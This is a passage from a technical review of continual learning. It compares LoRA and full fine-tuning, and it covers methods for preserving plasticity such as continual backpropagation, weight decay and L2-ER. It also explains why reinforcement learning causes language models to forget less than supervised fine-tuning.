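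*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that a simplified network can forget even when all the old data are replayed, and that learning the tasks with the clearest signal first can help. Replay also doesn't replace early exposure to specialised data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models that had seen such data in pretraining kept their advantage at every replay setting tested, which is consistent with what Feng and colleagues found for early exposure.

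### Giving new tasks their own weights

Freezing the old weights and adding new ones avoids overwriting altogether. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes progressive networks, in which each task gets a new network, called a column, with connections from the earlier, frozen columns so that it can use their features. However, this method requires knowing which task an input belongs to, and the connections multiply. If each column receives input from all the earlier ones, ten tasks need 45 sets of connections. Frozen features can also limit learning. In Li and Hoiem's bird experiment, the frozen network with added units lost nothing on ImageNet but scored 3.7 points lower on birds than the one trained with output matching.

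Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a much smaller addition. It freezes a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W:

W + γAB, where A is d × r and B is r × k

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r limits the change to r directions. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so keeping one adapter per task prevents forgetting if the developer knows which one to use. It is harder to tell how much the model forgets while the adapter is switched on, or when several tasks train the same adapter.

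*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, LoRA with rank 256 solved 22.4% of programming problems, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. But LoRA preserved more of the model's general ability, averaging 61.7% on tests of language and reasoning, compared with 54.5% for full fine-tuning. After similar training on mathematical web pages, LoRA again learned less, reaching 20.3% on school maths problems compared with 29.3%, but the two methods' general scores were almost the same.

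Later work has weakened the case for LoRA as a remedy. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the language model BERT's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA. Yet final accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA. These figures imply that accuracy right after training on each task averaged roughly 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA, so the LoRA model had learned much less that it could forget.

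In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across a range of learning rates, instead of using only the rate that gave the best results on the new task. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. This held for GPT-2 and for Llama-2-7B on maths, and they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' pattern when they used a single learning rate. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on maths and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. In contrast, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but notes that this isn't guaranteed.

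According to *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026), raising the rank helps the new task only until the rank matches the number of directions the task needs, while forgetting keeps growing. Liu and colleagues, however, generally found a better balance between learning and forgetting at higher ranks. These findings can be reconciled because a higher-rank adapter can forget more over a full training run, yet forget less than a lower-rank adapter when both have learned the same amount. Adapters also tend to use far fewer directions than their rank allows. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) added a reward for spreading the update more evenly across directions. In three models, this improved prediction of Wikipedia text at every tested rank of 16 or more and worsened the fit to the training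 data little or not at all.

### Which methods hold up in recent comparisons

Replay, which *The Finetuner's Fallacy* calls the most widely adopted defence, is still the standard that new methods have to beat. EWC in its original form now looks weaker. *From Weights to Features* (2026) reports that EWC raised a retention score from 0.92 to 0.973 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but was the worst of the methods compared at learning new tasks. Its overall score was only 0.008 higher than with no protection. A method that combined stored examples with a penalty on feature changes scored 0.601, effectively the same as the 0.602 for O-LoRA, which trains a separate adapter for each task and keeps the adapters' directions apart.

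*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that EWC reduced forgetting but severely impaired new learning. The paper's own method uses Fisher information to choose which new texts to train on. Models trained this way forgot less than half as much as those trained with the next-best method, though ordinary replay did slightly better on one language test. Avoiding new examples that cause forgetting could be useful where old data are unavailable, but it can't help if the new task depends on those examples.

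Weight penalties have worked better when combined with adapters. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026), two language models forgot less with EWC applied to low-rank updates than with O-LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also improved the balance between learning and forgetting with a similar penalty, using importance values estimated from the old domain.

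## Which methods keep a network able to learn?

Methods for preserving plasticity either restart parts of a network or restrain its weights and activity at every training step. Restarting a part returns it to small random weights like those it began with, but erases what it had learned. Restraints are meant to stop the damage from building up.

### Continual backpropagation

Continual backpropagation adds a slow trickle of restarts to ordinary training. After each gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

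1. Update a running score u of each unit's usefulness: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |activity| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights).
2. Add 1 to each unit's age. Only units above a minimum age, such as 100 updates, are eligible for replacement.
3. Multiply the number of eligible units by a small replacement rate and add the result to a counter.
4. When the counter passes 1, subtract 1 and replace the eligible unit with the lowest score. Draw new incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training, and set the outgoing weights, score and age to zero.

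A unit with an average activity of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and −0.2 has a score of about 0.1 × (|0.3| + |−0.2|) = 0.05. If its activity were 2, the score would be 1. With 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 updates.

A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it initially adds nothing to the network's output. Removing the old unit changes the output only slightly, because that unit contributed very little. The new unit can still learn, since the gradient for an outgoing weight depends on the unit's activity, which isn't zero. But its score starts at zero, so without the minimum age the algorithm would soon replace it again.

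An earlier version by Dohare and colleagues used a more elaborate score. It counted only how much a unit's activity varied around its average, and it favoured units with small incoming weights because they can change faster. A unit that always outputs 2 through a weight of 0.5 adds a constant 1 to the next unit's input, so a bias of 1 could replace it. The early algorithm gave such a unit a score of zero and added its average contribution to the next unit's bias when removing it. Every part of this score improved performance in their tests, but the journal version uses the simpler score.

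Continual backpropagation did better on the 5,000th two-category ImageNet task than on the first, whereas ordinary training declined to the level of a linear network. Its final accuracy was only slightly higher than that of a freshly initialised network, but Dohare and colleagues found that it reached its best accuracy on that task after about 10 passes through the data, while the fresh network took about 125. The surviving units evidently held features useful for new tasks. Continual backpropagation also eliminated the 5% deficit of ordinary training on the growing CIFAR-100 task, and it kept accuracy steady on scrambled digits over a wide range of replacement rates.

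In reinforcement learning, the results depended heavily on the settings unless the researchers added a little weight decay. With it, the simulated ant kept improving for 50 million steps on a floor with constant friction, where the standard agent's performance collapsed.

Continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent forgetting. The score it uses to choose which units to reinitialize reflects only current data, so a unit gets a low score if only an old task needs it. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term score based partly on how useful each unit was in the past.

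### Other ways to restart a network

*Shrink-and-perturb*, which Ash and Adams proposed for warm starts, changes every weight a little:

w ← s × w + noise

Here s is between 0 and 1, and the noise comes from a normal distribution. Ash and Adams applied the method when new data arrived. Later researchers also applied it at every step, with s just below 1 and very little noise.

Shrinking the weights mainly reduces a classifier's confidence. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, halving every weight divides the outputs by eight. If the scores for two categories were 8 and 0, they become 1 and 0. The network still picks the same category but gives it a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.9997, so a wrong answer is easier to reverse. Lyle and colleagues point out that in regression, shrinking the weights changes the predictions. The noise can reactivate dead units, but it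 also slightly damages everything the network has learned.

Shrink-and-perturb almost eliminated plasticity loss on scrambled digits with the right amount of noise, but too much noise made plasticity loss worse and too little had no effect. The method only partly helped on the growing CIFAR-100 task, and on the simulated ant it was not markedly better than weight decay alone.

*Recycling dormant units*, the method of Sokar and colleagues, restarts every unit whose relative activity is below a threshold. This usually does little harm to performance on the current task, but a dormant unit may detect something that appeared only in an earlier task. In a preliminary comparison on the ant task, Dohare and colleagues tried 15 combinations of threshold and restart interval. Even with the best combination, performance declined over time and was worse than with weight decay alone.

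*Resetting the last layers* destroys much more of what the network has learned. Nikishin and colleagues used such resets to help reinforcement learning agents recover from their early experiences. The earlier layers keep their features, but the network has to relearn how to use them, and any dead units in those layers remain. An agent with a large store of past experience to train on can recover quickly, but if it has little or none, a full reset returns its performance to the starting point.

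A more gradual alternative partially restarts every unit, and restarts the less useful ones more. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) reports that this method remained stable in reinforcement learning runs of 400 million steps, while methods that restart whole units became unstable.

### Decay towards zero or towards the starting weights

Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

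w ← (1 − ηλ) × w − η∇L

where λ sets the strength of the decay. It stops weights from growing and is already standard in much of deep learning. On the ImageNet tasks, it kept accuracy improving over at least 5,000 tasks. On scrambled digits, it slowed the loss of plasticity, but the share of dead units kept rising.

The formula shows why decay doesn't revive dead units. A dead ReLU unit gets no gradient, so only decay changes its weights. If its bias decays too, its summed input shrinks proportionally towards zero, for example from −3 to −1.5, but never becomes positive, so the unit stays dead unless its inputs change.

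Decay towards the initial weights w₀ doesn't have this limitation:

w ← w − ηλ × (w − w₀) − η∇L

If the same unit's summed input was +1 with its starting weights, decay now moves that input from −3 towards +1. The unit becomes active again when the input passes zero, three-quarters of the way.

*Forager* (2026) compares these methods in a test environment for agents that see only part of their surroundings. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, decay towards the initial weights completely prevented loss of plasticity, while ordinary decay and shrink-and-perturb mostly prevented it. DQN agents lost little plasticity even without these methods, which mostly helped them adapt faster after a switch.

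Both kinds of decay erode old knowledge. With ηλ = 0.0001, a weight that gets no gradient from the current task keeps 37% of its value (or of its distance from w₀) after 10,000 steps, and almost nothing after 100,000. Strong decay can also limit current learning. In the ant experiments, decay alone prevented collapse only when it was so strong that the agent got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. When decay was combined with continual backpropagation, a tenth of that strength was enough.

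### Normalisation, activation functions and spectral penalties

Layer normalisation rescales the summed inputs of a layer's units, separately for each example, so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Summed inputs of −5, −4 and −3 would make three ReLU units output 0. After normalisation they are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the third unit is active. But the first unit can still be dead if it has the lowest input on every example.

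This rescaling is useful just after a task switch. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* describes two phases in networks that memorise one set of random labels after another. In the first phase, training mainly reduces the network's confidence in the old labels, and the updates tend to push a unit's summed input in the same direction for all training examples. Many units stop activating during this phase. Some become active again in the second phase, as the network learns the new labels.

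Normalisation alone is often not enough, as experiments with scrambled digits have repeatedly shown. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) reports that a network with layer normalisation lost plasticity in all ten runs, with an average gap of 10.5 percentage points. The paper's explanation for loss of plasticity is that asymmetric activation functions keep pushing units' summed inputs down. But blocking that process in the normalised network left the gap at 10.7 points, so something else must have caused it. Dohare and colleagues tested a different kind of normalisation, which improved early accuracy but made the later decline steeper. The PPO agents in *Forager* had layer normalisation and still lost plasticity.

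Another approach is to use activation functions that pass some gradient for negative inputs as well as positive ones. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Concatenated ReLU (CReLU) gives each unit two outputs, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, so one of them is active unless the input is exactly zero. This doubles the number of incoming weights in the next layer.

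But a unit can stay active and still contribute too little. If a ReLU unit's summed input is positive on every example, the unit passes it on unchanged and so acts as a linear unit. A leaky ReLU unit also acts as a linear unit if its summed input has the same sign on every example. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* calls such units "zombie units". A network made up mostly of them has lost much of the benefit of its hidden layers, even if none of its units are dead.

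Spectral penalties keep the largest singular value of each weight matrix, the most the matrix can stretch any input, close to a target such as 1. If five layers each doubled a signal in some direction, it would come out 32 times as large, while signals in other directions might almost vanish. The penalty limits such imbalances, but estimating the singular values roughly doubled training time in one comparison by Prakash and colleagues.

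### Why combine several methods?

If plasticity can fail in several independent ways, fixing one won't fix the others. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* therefore looks for the best remedy for each cause and combines them. Layer normalisation controls the units' summed inputs and weight decay controls the growth of the weights, but neither method controls both.

Combining layer normalisation with weight decay worked well on variants of CIFAR-10 in which the labels or images changed every 75,000 steps. Three kinds of image network generally became more accurate over 20 tasks, with the same weak decay throughout. The combination also helped on wildlife photographs that came from one camera location after another. The researchers tried pairing layer normalisation with other remedies, such as a penalty on large gradients or an optimiser that accounts for curvature,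 but none consistently did better than weight decay did.

Reinforcement learning needed a different combination of methods, because weight decay interfered with learning in Atari games. Layer normalisation alone gave modest improvements there, but it couldn't fix the problem of large training targets. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step and discounts future rewards by 1% per step has to predict values of about 100, while its choice of action may change the value by only 1. The network's strongest feature direction can end up representing the constant 100.

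The remedy is to treat the prediction as a classification problem. The network assigns probabilities to fixed points on a scale, so a target of 3.25 becomes a probability of 0.75 for 3 and 0.25 for 4. The network can then represent large values without large outputs. In a simple test problem, this appeared to remove the loss of plasticity that remained after layer normalisation.

### Rewarding high rank while shrinking weights

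Prakash and colleagues combine weight decay with a reward for high effective rank, in a method they call L2-ER. Training minimises

L(w) + λ × (sum of squared weights) − β × (effective rank of the features)

The algorithm takes ordinary training steps on the first two terms and stores the network's recent features. At intervals, it computes the singular values of these features and takes a separate step that raises their effective rank, averaged over layers. For a layer of 1,000 units and 100 stored examples, computing the singular values takes on the order of ten million operations, which is manageable if the interval is long enough.

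The rank reward follows from their theory that networks need many curved directions in the loss. They add weight decay partly because it raises the curvature equally in every direction. That argument is weak, since the added curvature only pulls weights towards zero and doesn't help the network fit the new task. Smaller weights could help in other ways, such as making the network less overconfident when a task begins.

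The table shows which methods preserved plasticity in their experiments.

| Method | Scrambled digits | ImageNet pairs | Growing CIFAR-100 | Ant, changing friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | No | No |
| Rank reward alone | No | No | No | No |
| Weight decay | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continual backpropagation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with decay |
| Layer normalisation and decay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
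| Spectral penalty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| L2-ER | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

L2-ER was the only method that worked in all four settings, and on scrambled digits it raised accuracy even before any decline would normally begin. Each experiment used five runs, or ten for ImageNet, and the results were sensitive to the size of the rank steps. Prakash and colleagues have not tested the method on language models, but they expect it would have to be limited to selected layers or adapters there.

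Two entries conflict with the results of Dohare and colleagues, who found that weight decay was enough on the ImageNet pairs and that continual backpropagation was enough on CIFAR-100. Unlike Dohare and colleagues, Prakash and colleagues did not reset the readout between ImageNet tasks, and by default they made 20 passes through each task's data instead of 250. On CIFAR-100, they left out random changes to the images and a schedule that lowers the learning rate during each stage. A method that works on one version of a benchmark may therefore not work on another.

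### Resetting weights before transfer

Most developers fine-tune a pretrained network only once or a few times. Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026), in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, tested whether a single partial reset helps in that case. They took three image networks pretrained on ImageNet, reset the 5%, 10% or 25% of weights closest to zero, and fine-tuned the networks on brain scans, texture photographs and fruit photographs. They tried each percentage with four kinds of new value, which made 12 variants. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from ordinary fine-tuning to the best variant.

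| Network | Textures | Brain scans | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet (0.5 million weights) | +2.4 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50 (25.6 million) | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| ViT-B16 (86.6 million) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

The best variants set the weights to the mean of the pretrained weights, with or without a little noise. Larger random values made the results worse. Training was sometimes shorter, with ResNet-50 needing an average of 129 passes over the textures instead of 218.

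These gains are weak evidence that resetting helps. Choosing the best of 12 variants would make resetting look better even if it had no effect, and several of the differences were not statistically significant. For ViT-B16 on textures, Coetzer and colleagues report a significant gain of 0.16 points, which is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation of about 0.9 between runs. They also didn't compare the pretrained networks with fresh ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks had lost plasticity before the reset.

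### Does a network need a source of randomness?

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough for lasting plasticity and that a network also needs "a random, non-gradient component". Their evidence for the first claim is strong if "gradient descent" means descent on the current task's loss alone. The evidence that randomness is necessary is mixed even in their own paper, because weight decay adds no randomness yet preserved plasticity through 5,000 ImageNet tasks.

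In that experiment, however, the researchers also reset the readout to zero at every task switch. This non-gradient, though not random, intervention may have helped weight decay succeed. But L2-ER, the spectral penalty and layer normalisation with decay all preserved plasticity on the ImageNet pairs without resetting the readout, adding noise or restarting units. Decay towards the initial weights also worked in *Forager* without any new random numbers, although the initial weights were themselves random.

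Randomness can revive a dead unit or separate two identical units, which a gradient can't do. Joudaki and colleagues proved that gradient descent keeps identical units identical. Regularisation may work by preventing networks from getting into these states. A random component is therefore one effective way to preserve plasticity, but the experiments don't show that it is necessary. They also can't show that any method works indefinitely, because the longest sequence had 5,000 tasks.

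In the table below, privileged information means anything beyond the current stream of data, such as the times at which tasks change. None of the methods protects old knowledge.

| Method | Target | Privileged information | Effect on old knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | All accumulated damage | When to reset | Erases everything |
| Resetting the last layers | Late layers fixed on early data | When to reset | Erases those layers, keeps early features |
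| Shrink-and-perturb | Large weights, dead units | None if applied at every step | Fades unused weights and adds noise to all |
| Continual backpropagation | Units with little current use | None | Erases units that only old tasks need |
| Recycling dormant units | Nearly silent units | None | Erases old features that are silent now |
| Weight decay | Growing weights | None | Fades unused weights |
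| Decay towards initial weights | Drift from the starting weights | None, but needs a copy of them | Returns unused weights to their random start |
| Layer normalisation | Drifting summed inputs | None | No direct effect |
| Leaky ReLU, CReLU | Dead units | None | No direct effect |
| Spectral penalty | Unbalanced weight matrices | None | May alter weights that old tasks need |
| L2-ER | Low feature rank, large weights | None | Fades unused weights and alters features |
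| Partial reset before transfer | Weights close to zero | When the new task starts | Not measured |

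## Why do some ways of fine-tuning language models cause less forgetting?

Developers mostly fine-tune language models in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with answers, usually written by people or a stronger model. Each update raises the probability of those answers, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and, in most versions, low-scoring ones less likely. Several studies have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

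### Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy

A training run that learns more of a new task often forgets more too, so a fair comparison of methods has to hold new learning fixed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with each method under different settings, then compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of accuracy on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems, chemistry questions or software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

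The answers used for supervised fine-tuning in maths and chemistry came from stronger models. For reinforcement learning, the researchers mainly used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. They rewarded only correct results and added no penalty for moving away from the base model (the model before fine-tuning).

As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. In maths, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the old scores. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry led to the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

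In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the two largest models, the table shows the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
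|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In three of the six rows, reinforcement learning also learned more of the new task.

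### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method caused it. The best they found was the KL divergence between the base model and the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task:

KL(base ‖ new) = sum over answers y of p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the base model's probability of answer y and q(y) is the fine-tuned model's. Developers can estimate this during training without any old data.

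The strongest evidence comes from a very small network that first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Over many runs with both methods, a quadratic function of KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in hidden activity for 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

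Because the digit task is simple, the researchers could work out which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. In this setting, forgetting depended more on which answers the network learned than on the training algorithm.

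### An example with three answers

Suppose a base model answers a question with A, B or C, and both A and B are correct. The table shows three ways to raise its accuracy from 50% to 98%.

| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL(base ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exact reweighting | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
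| Supervised, labels mostly B | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.9 |

Exact reweighting takes probability away from C and shares it between A and B in their original ratio of four to one. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training works roughly like this. It can reinforce only answers that the model already produces, so the trained model stays close to the base model. An outside source isn't limited to those answers and may always give B, which the model rarely chose. Training on its answers then produces a model that is just as accurate but much further from the base model. Labels that were mostly A would have given a distance of only 1.5, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to move a model far.

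They prove that, among all distributions that always give a correct answer, exact reweighting is the closest to the base model. They also prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest solution the model can represent, but only under strong assumptions, including that each round of training fits the reweighted answers almost exactly. Ordinary gradient steps on the three answers' scores don't meet this assumption. They raise A's score faster than B's because A is already more common, which produces the third row. The proofs also measure the distance in the opposite direction, KL(new ‖ base). In the example, this gives 0.6, 0.7 and 2.1, which is the same order, but the two directions can give different orders in other cases.

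### Why the answers should come from the current model

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry task with four methods, covering every combination. The two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they also trained on wrong ones. This fits the earlier observation that collisions, in which an update contradicts a confident prediction, are rare when a model trains on its own answers.

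Chen and colleagues tested two other possible causes. Many versions of reinforcement learning include a penalty for moving away from the base model, but removing it made little difference to forgetting except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little in most cases.

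To limit forgetting, the answers also have to come from a recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the initial model once and used them for supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot far more than with reinforcement learning at similar accuracy. The KL explanation does not easily account for this, because correct answers sampled from the base model follow exactly the reweighted distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues prove is closest. A likely reason is that a dataset holds only a few samples from that distribution, and repeated training on them makes the model favour those particular answers. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting in Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This takes less computation than reinforcement learning, which generates new answers at every step.

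Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, although the KL divergences they minimise suggest the opposite. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target ‖ model), which penalises the model for missing any answer the target includes. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model ‖ target), which allows the model to leave out some of the target's answers, so it might seem more likely to drop old behaviour. Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain the discrepancy. When the model was a single bell curve that had to stretch or move from old behaviour to new, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more. When the model had separate curves for old and new behaviour, supervised training took probability from the old curve, while reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact.

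*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a model with two well-separated behaviours, supervised training on new data alone eventually removes all the probability from the old behaviour. Reinforcement learning disturbs the old behaviour by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the behaviours get further apart. However, the analysis defines the target for reinforcement learning to include the old behaviour, which gives reinforcement learning an advantage over supervised training without replay.

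### Where KL divergence fails as a predictor

Later evidence on KL divergence is mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that both safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuning on school maths moved models further from their starting point. Larger models lost less, so the same KL divergence doesn't always mean the same amount of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that KL divergence had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on one dataset but often a negative one on another. Each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, so neither result is firm. Chen and colleagues also found that the relationship didn't always hold.

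It may fail because it measures the wrong prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks, so KL divergence on a new task can track it only if the tasks are similar enough. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For answers of up to 100 tokens scored 0 or 1, a divergence of 0.0002 per token guarantees a fall of at most 10 percentage points. With a divergence of 0.02 the limit is 100 points, so the guarantee is useful only for very small changes.

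They also show that reinforcement learning can cause a lot of forgetting over a longer sequence of tasks. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent visual reasoning tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts.

| Method | Average accuracy right after each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
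| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty on the new task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a later version of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| GSPO with protected weights | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GSPO still lost about 14 points on average, compared with 22 for supervised fine-tuning. The last row is the method Luo and colleagues propose, which penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. They use how far each weight moved as a low-compute substitute for the importance values in elastic weight consolidation. The ordinary KL penalty reduced forgetting somewhat in this model, but not consistently across three model sizes.

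### What happens inside the model

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal mechanisms. They studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Using chemistry questions, they replaced heads' activity on one question with activity from another and trained a mask to find the heads that controlled the answer. They call this set of heads a circuit. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it contained 297 heads, just over half of the model's total.

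After two passes through the new data, the supervised model's circuit still included 59.0% of those heads, compared with 72.5% for the reinforcement learning model. The reinforcement learning model learned the new task more slowly and forgot less, even though its outputs had moved further from the base model's in KL divergence. This suggests that a model's outputs can change considerably while much of the circuit that produces them stays the same.

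The study's design weakens this conclusion. Rojas Nunez and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They measured KL divergence on the old benchmarks, so their result doesn't directly test the predictor proposed in *RL's Razor*. They also identified the circuits with questions from the new task's subject, so the preserved heads may not be the ones the old abilities depend on. They tested only one model and one new task.

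### Lower and loss-adaptive learning rates

Developers who stay with supervised fine-tuning can change the size of the updates. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, start from an upper bound on how much one step can raise the loss on old data. The effect of a step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the length of the gradient, and the gradient's length is at most proportional to the square root of the current loss L. To keep this bound constant, their method, FINCH, sets the learning rate to

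η = κ / √L

where κ is a constant. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. In practice, they average the loss over recent batches and cap the rate. Updates are therefore small at the start, when the new material is unfamiliar, and grow as the model learns it.

The table gives results for learning facts about 200 invented authors. The changes are averages over four old benchmarks, in percentage points.

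| Method | Qwen3-4B, new task | Old benchmarks | Llama-3-8B, new task | Old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Low fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Skipping difficult tokens | 53.8% | +0.6 | 50.8% | −3.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Skipping difficult tokens prevented the models from learning, presumably because the new facts were the difficult tokens. FINCH still trains on these tokens, but with smaller steps. Prashant and colleagues added up the average changes for both models on three tasks and report a total loss of 3.9 points with FINCH and 61.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, a reduction of 93%. These totals subtract gains from losses. For example, Llama-3-8B's score fell by 4.2 points on one common-sense benchmark and rose by 2.2 on another. FINCH also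 made Qwen3-4B's stated confidence less accurate, though by less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The bound ignores the direction of the gradient, which determines whether a step harms old knowledge at all, so it can't show that the square root is the best choice. The low fixed rate may also have done poorly partly because the model received too few updates. When Marek and colleagues trained small models to the same loss on Spanish text, lower learning rates reduced forgetting of English. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps but reduced forgetting very little further.

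### Replaying text the model writes itself

Language models can generate their own replay data, which helps when developers have no access to the original training text. Before fine-tuning, Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model and prompt it with only the marker that begins a document. Even after instruction training, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated text that looked like pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, a history of the Cinderella story, and the start of a Python program.

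One method applies a KL penalty during fine-tuning to text that approximates what the model knew before. The penalty keeps the model's predictions on this text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. It therefore covers old behaviour, which is where Luo and colleagues argue it should be applied. Ordinary next-token training on the same text has the same gradient on average, but the gradient is noisier because it uses one sampled token at each position instead of the full set of probabilities.

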